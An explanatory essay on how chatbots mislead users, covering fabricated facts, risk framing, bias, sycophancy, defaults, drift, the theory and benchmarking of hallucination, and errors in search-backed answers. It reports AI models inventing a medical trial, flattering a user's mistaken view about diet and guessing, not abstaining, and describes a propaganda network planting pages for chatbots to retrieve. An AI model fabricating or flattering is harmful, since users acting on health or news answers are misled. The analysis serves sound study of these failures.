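# How generative AI can mislead its users: fabricated facts, bias, framing, defaults and drift

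## How an AI answer can leave a user with a false or one-sided picture

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound on request. Its most familiar form is the chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that answers questions in ordinary language. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed review of the research, put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). People ask these systems about their health, money and politics, and some come away believing something false, or something true but one-sided, which can happen without anyone intending to mislead them.

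How often an AI system gives wrong or slanted answers is a separate question from how much those answers change what users believe, how sure they are and what they do. An error does little damage if nobody believes it. An answer can also steer a decision without saying anything false, by leaving out the alternatives.

### The system behind the answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, one word or part of a word at a time. During pretraining, developers run an enormous number of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) whenever it predicts badly. Then, during post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it further on selected data and rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Bengio and colleagues note that the aim of predicting the next word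 well only partly aligns with that of giving accurate, helpful answers.

An AI product is also more than its model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. Without web access, the answer comes from patterns in the model's weights, which don't cover anything after the training data end. With web search, the system first fetches pages and gives their text to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The answer can then draw on recent sources, but it can also repeat their errors. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, which in February 2025 presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

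### One question about blood pressure

Suppose a woman who had a high blood pressure reading at a check-up asks a chatbot whether she should start medication, adding that changing her diet probably wouldn't do much. The chatbot agrees about the diet. It cites a large trial, with journal and year, tells her that treatment cuts the risk of a heart attack or stroke by a quarter, and suggests lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. A month later she asks again and gets an equally well-written answer advising her to work on diet and exercise before considering pills.

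The trial does not exist. This is a hallucination, or fabricated fact, which is a plausible false statement that a model presents as true. Models hallucinate partly because they learn to continue text plausibly, whether or not the facts support it. Hallucinations are most easily confused with admissions of doubt. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that only confident errors should count as hallucinations, since "I'm not sure, but maybe" warns the reader to check. A model that declines to answer is abstaining, which is different from making an error.

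Researchers have been loose about what they count as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Readers therefore may not be able to compare two published hallucination rates without knowing how each study counted "I don't know" answers.

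If the assistant had found the phantom trial on a website, the claim would be just as false, but the model would have passed on misinformation instead of inventing it. "Misinformation" here means false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), a study by the fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, uses the word more narrowly, for falsehoods spread by people who don't know they are false, and calls falsehoods spread knowingly "disinformation". Shao uses "misinformation" in the broader sense, with disinformation as the deliberate kind. The broader sense suits AI better because we can call a fabricated trial misinformation without having to settle what a language model "knew".

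Suppose the claim that treatment cuts the risk by a quarter is correct. If the woman's ten-year risk is 8% without the drug and 6% with it, the relative reduction is 25% and the absolute reduction is 2 percentage points. Fifty people like her would have to take the drug for ten years for one of them to avoid a heart attack or stroke. All three figures describe the same benefit, but the relative figure alone doesn't show how large the risk was to begin with. As *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well* points out, halving a risk can mean going from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%.

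Choosing among such figures is a form of framing, which means choosing what wording to use, what to emphasize and what to leave out when presenting the same facts. Framing can greatly affect people's decisions. A review of risk communication, *What do we know about communicating risk?*, describes a study in which few patients with high blood pressure would have refused treatment when told the relative reduction in risk, but 23% would have refused when told the absolute reduction, 32% when told the number needed to treat, and 56% when told their personal probability of benefit. According to the review, the studies on framing and patients are few and fairly small, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

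The refusal rates alone don't show which framing misled people, because some patients who refused may have dismissed a benefit they would have wanted. *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions*, a randomized trial run with Norway's public broadcaster, used a better measure. Volunteers rated how much they cared about avoiding cardiovascular disease and about the drawbacks of taking medication, and the researchers tested which presentation led to choices that best fitted those ratings. By that standard, true statements mislead someone when they lead her to a choice she would have rejected, given her own values, if she had seen the fuller picture.

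Bias is error or emphasis that leans the same way across many answers, so a single slanted framing is not enough to count as bias. If the assistant habitually gave benefits as relative figures and side effects as absolute ones, its answers would favour drugs across thousands of conversations. Random error has no consistent direction. If the assistant overstated the benefit to half of patients and understated it equally to the other half, the average would be right, but every patient would still be misinformed.

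The assistant also named a single pill, lisinopril, and so made a choice for the woman that she didn't know was open. The American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025) lists several first-line classes of drug: thiazide-type diuretics, long-acting dihydropyridine calcium channel blockers, and the group of ACE inhibitors and ARBs, which includes lisinopril. The College's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025) adds that healthy behaviours remain the first line of care for all adults. The assistant's choice was a default, meaning an option, wording or answer that takes effect unless the user asks for another. An open recommendation would have shown her the alternatives and a reason for preferring one, so that she could argue with it.

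The same guideline also contradicts what the assistant told her about diet. The assistant showed sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Unlike bias, which pushes everyone the same way, sycophancy pushes each person further toward the view they already favored. If someone had said that diet would surely be enough, the assistant might have agreed with them too. A sycophantic system could therefore look balanced when its answers are averaged over all users.

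The changed advice a month later may be a case of model drift, which is change over time in how a deployed AI system answers, whether or not its name changes. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes two kinds. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it is delivered, for example with new safety filters or settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. The response doesn't show the user either kind of change, and *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that deployed systems often change without explicit notice.

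The change may instead be due to chance, because chatbots usually pick their words with some randomness, and the same question can get two different answers on the same afternoon. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version's answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when the researchers repeated their questions. Small differences in the user's wording can also matter. One changed answer is therefore weak evidence of drift. Showing drift requires asking the same questions many times before and after the suspected change. Drift can also make answers better, and the woman's second answer is closer to the guideline than her first.

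### From output to action

A misleading statement from an AI system does harm only if the user notices it, accepts it with some confidence, still believes it when there is a decision to make, and acts on it. Some users drop out at each step, and the losses multiply. The woman may skim past the trial, look it up and find nothing, or forget it before her appointment. Her doctor may prescribe the drug for reasons unrelated to the trial.

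Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues applied a similar chain of questions. Fact-checkers at Full Fact assessed 112 items involving known or suspected AI content from January 2025 to March 2026. They asked whether each item created a substantively false understanding, whether enough people believed it to cause some specific harm, and whether those people had the means and motive to act. They judged that 66 items had little or no potential to cause such harm. In 17 of these the claim was only narrowly inaccurate, in 19 the topic was inconsequential, in 24 too few people believed the claim, and in six the believers lacked the capacity or motivation to act.

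Most of the claims failed the test, which is striking because Full Fact chooses claims partly for their potential to hurt people. But these are judgments about potential harm, and nearly all the items were videos, audio clips or images; only two contained text from a chatbot. People come across a fake video while scrolling, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about her own pills already has the prescription and a reason to act on the reply. A false reply is therefore probably more likely to lead to harm in her case.

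Users can also come away with a false picture when an AI's statements are true. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, they mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

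Some of the loss came from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the relevant information. Some also came from how people used the replies. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and 38.7% of the conditions participants finally listed were correct. Participants were barely better than chance at picking the good suggestions from the bad. The models' advice also varied. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. These models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a higher score for the model alone would not show that its users do better.

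A misleading answer can also undermine a user's autonomy, even if no one is physically harmed. Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as a capacity for self-rule. It requires authenticity (values and motives that are really one's own) and agency (the freedom and ability to act on them), and both depend on competence, the ability to understand and plan. Poor or biased information threatens authenticity by distorting how people form beliefs and values, and competence by interfering with informed reasoning. Even if lisinopril turns out to be what the woman needs, she would have chosen it because of a trial that never took place and without knowing her other options.

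*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgments of 272 experts, likewise includes the loss of autonomy in its definition of the risk from false or misleading information. But one comment in that study, made in a discussion of how much misinformation people already absorb from ordinary media, was that the extra harm "has a ceiling". Bengio and colleagues also say that AI makes complex subjects easier to understand, and they concede that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for people's dealings with AI and little access to data on real use. The link from bad information to weaker autonomy is plausible, but so far it rests mostly on argument.

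### How researchers measure an effect on people

People who rely on chatbots differ from those who don't in age, interests and prior beliefs, so you can't learn much about a chatbot's effect just by comparing the two groups. Experimenters therefore assign people at random to use the AI or not. The groups are then alike on average at the start, so a later difference too large to be explained by chance must come from using the AI.

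The choice of comparison group matters as much as random assignment. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants with an AI model, so the AI users did worse. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. A control group without AI shows the effect of having the assistant at all. To isolate the effect of the made-up trial, an experimenter would need a control group that received the same answer without it.

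*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) argues that recording only whether a user accepted an AI's answer is too crude, and that studies should measure the direction and size of the change in belief. A yes-or-no question would miss, for example, a user going from 55% to 95% sure of the same opinion.

When an outcome is yes or no, such as whether a person names a correct condition, the simplest way to compare two results is to give the difference between their percentages in percentage points. A fall from 45% to 30% is 15 percentage points, but it is also a fall of one third. A headline writer can exploit that ambiguity, as the assistant did with the blood-pressure drug.

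Standardised effect sizes make it possible to compare studies that use different scales. One of them, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around the average. If an AI group rates a drug's benefit at 60 out of 100, a control group rates it at 50, and the standard deviation is 25, then d is 10/25, or 0.4. By a rule of thumb from the statistician Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. However, a small shift in a decision about surgery may matter more than a large shift in a preference between films.

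Cohen's h similarly measures the size of the difference between two proportions. It is calculated as h = 2·arcsin(√p₁) − 2·arcsin(√p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions and the angles are in radians. The formula gives more weight to differences near 0% or 100%. A drop from 45% to 30% gives an h of about 0.31, while a drop from 16% to 1%, also 15 points, gives about 0.62 because it nearly eliminates the behaviour.

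## Why language models invent facts, and how often

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces invented facts to two stages of a model's development. Pretraining, in which the model learns to imitate text, leaves it producing some falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from was true. Post-training could teach it to abstain instead, but developers mostly judge models by tests that reward guessing. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, so they have first-hand knowledge of this process but also a stake in how people explain its failures.

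In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, as a test for their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know. For an earlier version of the paper, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

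### From sorting statements to writing them

False statements in the training data explain some errors, but Kalai and colleagues leave them out of their model of pretraining, in which every training text is true and some texts include "I don't know". They then work out how often a system that has learned the patterns of such text will still write something false.

Kalai and colleagues reach their result through an easier task, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem. The task is to label statements as valid or as errors, when half come from the true training text and half are picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every possible text. A statement is labeled valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and an error otherwise.

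The mistakes a model makes in this sorting task put a floor under the falsehoods it writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a text the model generates is false. The misclassification rate is the share of the mixed pile that the model labels wrongly, which would be 50% for someone flipping a coin. The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. A question about one person's birthday has two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, so the term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so the term is so large that we can't learn anything from the formula.

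The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes texts above the cutoff and how often such texts occur in the language it is learning to imitate. If the model writes them 60% of the time and they make up 55% of that language, δ is 0.05. This differs from the usual sense of calibration, in which stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days.

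The factor of two comes from comparing a statement's weight in the mixed pile with the probability that the model writes it. The |E| falsehoods share half the pile equally, so each has a weight of 1/(2|E|). If the model gives a falsehood a probability above the cutoff of 1/|E|, that is more than twice its weight in the pile. The model can also misclassify true statements by giving them probabilities below the cutoff. If these statements make up 10% of the training text, they are 5% of the pile. A calibrated model then also writes texts from below the cutoff about 10% of the time. Hardly any of those texts can be true, because there are at most |V| true statements below the cutoff, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. Misclassifying 5% of the pile therefore corresponds to a falsehood rate of nearly 10% in what the model writes.

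Not every model must hallucinate, because a program that replies "I don't know" to everything never writes a falsehood. The formula allows for this through δ. If only 10% of the training text consists of such replies, the program's δ is 0.9, and the floor disappears. Pretraining tends to reduce δ because it rewards models for imitating the training text. If a model gives the texts above the cutoff too much or too little probability overall, scaling all their probabilities down or up improves its predictions. The argument therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining. An assistant that abstains when it should is badly calibrated in this sense, which Kalai and colleagues consider desirable.

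### Facts with no pattern

How many statements a model misclassifies depends on whether there is a pattern to learn. Spelling follows rules, so pretrained models rarely misspell words. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates this with pet photos. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs if it is given millions of labelled photos, but it can't learn to work out a pet's birthday from a photo, however many it is given.

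Some errors come from a model's design. Language models take in text as chunks of several letters, which makes them poor at counting letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the share that appears only once in the pretraining data gives a rough minimum for a pretrained model's error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times in the data, and models rarely get them wrong.

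Facts that appear only once in the training data matter to the proof because they show how much the data leave out. The proof doesn't assume that models reproduce these facts incorrectly. A model could memorize every birthday in its training data, including those that appear once. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has spotted many species only once should expect more of the next birds to be new species than one who has seen every species dozens of times. Alan Turing used this idea to estimate the chance that the next observation will be something new as roughly the share of observations so far that occurred once.

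If birthdays that appear only once make up 20% of the data, that suggests about 20% of the birthdays people ask about are missing from it. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats these missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training, because training cannot depend on an answer that never appeared. The model can tell right dates from wrong ones no better than chance for those birthdays, so it mislabels half. Half of 20% is 10%, and the factor of two brings it back to 20%.

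The full statement subtracts a few corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples that are one-off facts, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The term with N allows for bad luck in which facts turned up. With a million examples it takes nearly 12 points off the 20%, and with a billion only half a point, so the result has force only for very large bodies of data. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated algorithm whose error rate stays close to s. In this setting, then, the floor is about as high as a floor could be.

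The theorem's setting is artificial, though. Every question has one right answer, which can be written in only one way and is drawn at random, independently of all the others. The training data contain no errors and consist of the same kinds of question that users will ask later. Kalai and colleagues argue that more realistic data would mean even more mistakes. That seems right for errors in the data, but dropping the independence assumption could mean fewer mistakes. You can often guess roughly when someone was born from the year she graduated, and many of the facts people ask chatbots about come with similar clues. The theorem therefore fits arbitrary facts, such as the dates in a local obituary, better than facts that can be partly inferred from others, such as which drug a guideline recommends.

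It doesn't explain the made-up trial in the blood-pressure answer very well either. Books and articles tend to be mentioned several times, on their authors' websites, in CVs and in other people's reference lists, so few of them should be one-offs. Yet made-up references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. That may be true, but their sharpest result still doesn't cover these hallucinations. However, they report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

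Hallucination is still not inevitable in a finished product. OpenAI lists its inevitability among the misconceptions it wants to correct, arguing that a model can always abstain. But avoiding errors this way limits what a model can write. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid text or fail to produce some valid text. A program that looked up stored answers and otherwise said "I don't know" would avoid inventing facts, but it could write very little.

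### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

After pretraining, developers use several techniques that reduce hallucination, and rates have fallen considerably since the early models. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining hallucination largely to how developers score models. On most tests, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Even a birthday guessed at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, which adds up over thousands of questions.

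Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten influential tests from four leaderboards, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 out of 10 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors could earn 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, also reports calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. But calibration doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that got every answer wrong and gave each one 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

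A model's accuracy score can hide how often it gives wrong answers. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly, got 76.8% wrong and abstained on 2.6%. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, got 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When researchers told both models that only correct answers counted and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% and overtook o4-mini, which stayed at about 20%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower at first because it abstained more often, not because it knew less.

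Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimize for scores on such rankings when they choose data, designs and training methods. Their claim is plausible, but they don't measure how much the rankings shape the models people use. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below an older model on this test, so accuracy can't be the only thing developers care about.

### What a wrong answer should cost

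The obvious remedy is to take points off for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose L points, and an abstention earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × L

Guessing pays when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (1 + L) > L, so a model should answer only when p is greater than the threshold

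t = L/(1 + L)

A penalty of 1 gives 1/2, a penalty of 3 gives 3/4, and a penalty of 9 gives 9/10. The last column of the table shows what happens to an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above (t) | Average score for an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

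Wrong answers should not all carry the same penalty, because a made-up meaning for an abbreviation does little damage but a made-up weight limit for an elevator could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which are test questions that state the penalty for a wrong answer. A model can then guess freely when there is no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high.

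In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models. They added a simple check against hallucination, in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. Each cell below gives the score out of 100 without the check and then with it. "Net score" is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to L = 1.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, rule stated (L = 0) | Net score, no rule stated | Net score, rule stated (L = 1) |
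|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

When no rule was stated, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from about 28% to 9%. It also lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would leave it out. When the rule was stated, the check helped every model at every penalty.

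Part of that last result follows from the design. When errors carried no penalty, the researchers changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the small gains in accuracy come from having a second try. I find the effect of simply stating the rule more informative.

At L = 1, with no check, it raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. But the models were still badly overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

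Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real life, because users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be. Their three categories of right, wrong and abstaining also don't include hedged answers such as "I would guess", which are often the most useful an assistant could give.

Asking a model to be more cautious can make it withhold correct answers as well as errors. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on PopQA, a set of questions that leans toward little-known facts. Whenever a model abstained, they made it guess anyway to see whether it had withheld an error or a correct answer. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions, and Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answered almost none. By abstaining, GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of its errors but also more than half of its correct answers.

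The researchers then told GPT-5 mini that it would score +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. They also asked for its confidence and added some principles about honesty. With these instructions, it answered 56% of the questions, caught 64% of its errors and kept 81% of its correct answers. By the same algebra as before, answering beats abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 70%. A model that judged its chances well would therefore have been wrong in fewer than 30% of its answers. GPT-5 mini was wrong in 35.5%, down from 53% with no instructions.

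### What happens inside a model that answers anyway

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal sign that the answer is missing. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such a sign in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They mixed ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, which either had no definite answer or came with a text that left out the necessary information.

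Before a model writes the first word of a reply, it scores every word or word fragment it could begin with. The researchers took the highest score among openings that lead into an answer, such as "According to", and subtracted the highest score among openings that lead into an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference predicted that the model would answer. This measure matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

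The difference was generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did have some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But on average, the difference still favored answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer adds its contribution to a running total. Nguyen and colleagues turned components up and down and found that a small subset, typically about 5%, drives the decision to answer or abstain. The components that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers. Those that promote abstaining are mostly in later layers, where the total already leans heavily toward an answer, and they are often too weak to reverse that lean.

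Moderately strengthening the abstaining components cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised needless abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small add-on program that read the signals from all the relevant components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by themselves, and it cut needless abstentions to 12.7%.

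Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a failure of control rather than knowledge, which fits the theory. Pretraining can't supply a birthday that appears nowhere in the data, but it can leave a model with a usable sign that the birthday is missing. The experiment doesn't test whether accuracy-based scoring keeps that sign weak. It also covers only questions the model has no way to answer. The mechanism could be different when a chatbot gives the wrong year for a real trial, because that question has an answer.

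### How often current models get facts wrong

The best current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) draws its questions from academic and industry sources in six domains, including health, law and software engineering. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention earns nothing, so the test rewards guessing only when a model is more than 50% confident. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, and that the best scored only slightly above zero.

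Models have improved so much that Artificial Analysis removed the questions in its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark that had become too easy. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools such as web search, and its scores are not comparable with the old ones. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore answered about 12% wrongly, and it abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 9%.

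Its "hallucination rate", however, is about 57%. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

12 / (12 + 9) ≈ 57%

Because the published scores are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. The rate covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly, and it is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are false. Someone reading Fable 5.2's reply to one of these questions would probably care more about how often the answers it gives are wrong. It tried to answer roughly 91% of the questions and got about 13% of those wrong.

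The hallucination rate can also rise when a model gets better. Fable 5.2 now leaves 9% of the questions unanswered. If it learned the right answers to some of these, cutting that share to 4%, and made as many errors as before, its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 75%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has a hallucination rate of about 4%, so it answers at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, no more than a third of Fable 5.2's share. But it also gives fewer right answers. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy at this setting can't be much above 66%.

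Which model is more reliable depends on how serious an error is. Suppose, for illustration, that Gemini 4 Carbon gets 60% of questions right and so about 1.6% wrong. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 58. With a penalty of 3 points the scores are 43 and 55, and with a penalty of 9 they are −29 and 46. A quiz team would be better off with Fable 5.2, and somebody relying on a model's memory alone to check drug doses would be better off with Gemini 4 Carbon. This assumes that neither model changes its behavior when told the stakes, though the SimpleQA experiment suggests they would to some extent.

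A low rate doesn't prove that a model has much knowledge, either. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, comes third on the list with 8%. OpenAI has made a related point: a small model that has learned no Māori can simply answer "I don't know", whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate how reliable its answers are.

Recent models have sometimes gained on this test by answering more often. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the older set of questions, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026) likewise attributed the earlier Claude Fable 5's top score to high accuracy rather than few hallucinations. Opus 4.8 handled 9% of the questions in Fable 5's place, so that score reflects both models.

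Scoring has also started to change. Kalai and colleagues had asked for the main leaderboards to stop treating declining to answer as a failure, and Artificial Analysis has partly done so. Its overall ranking of AI models now gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations.

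## False claims and misread sources in AI systems that search the web

Google says AI answers are more accurate when the model searches the web than when it relies on its own knowledge alone. But the accuracy of a search-backed answer also depends on which pages the system finds and how well the model reads them. A wrong answer still comes with links, so it can look better supported than one from memory.

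### From question to cited answer

Suppose the woman with the high blood pressure reading puts her question to a chatbot that searches the web. The system turns her message into one or more search queries. A search index returns matching pages, and the system selects some of them, or passages from them, for the language model to read. The model writes a summary, and the system attaches links that should support each statement.

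A user's remark that diet probably wouldn't do much may end up in the search query and bring up pages that agree with her. There may be no reliable page about her situation. A supplement company may have written one of the pages the system selects. The model may mistake an old guideline for the current one, or confuse the two groups in a trial. The link it gives may lead to a page about something else.

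Researchers have looked most closely at Google's AI Overviews, which reach more than two billion people. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026. A typical Overview cited eight pages. About 30% of the cited websites did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search, so Google evidently chooses sources for Overviews differently. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the cited sites averaged about 0.73, above the average for the whole first page (0.62) and slightly below that for its top three links (0.75).

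*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared the pages that Overviews cited for health questions with the top five ordinary results. The cited pages came more often from commercial publishers such as WebMD and less often from academic hospitals and government health services. They also scored lower on four of six quality criteria, though the differences were small.

### Missing pages and planted pages

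When a false story is new, the only pages that mention it may be those that repeat it. Researchers call this lack of reliable sources a data void. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

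A model can also report that a source denies something when the source simply doesn't mention it. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, describes how the search chatbot Perplexity answered a question about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

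Chatbots used to avoid many such mistakes by declining to answer. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news. The Decoder reports that in August 2024, ten chatbots repeated the false claims 18% of the time and declined to answer 31% of the time. A year later, with web search, they repeated false claims 35% of the time and never declined. If all the other responses corrected the claim, corrections also rose, from 51% to 65%. But among the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%.

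Search may not be the only cause of that rise. Developers had also changed their chatbots to respond to more prompts, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that when 11 chatbots were tested on ten false claims in January 2026, they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

Some people publish false pages specifically for AI systems to find. A Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network aims to influence chatbots' answers and makes little effort to persuade readers directly.

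NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard to test how often chatbots and search engines repeat state propaganda. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote one neutral question about each and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise.

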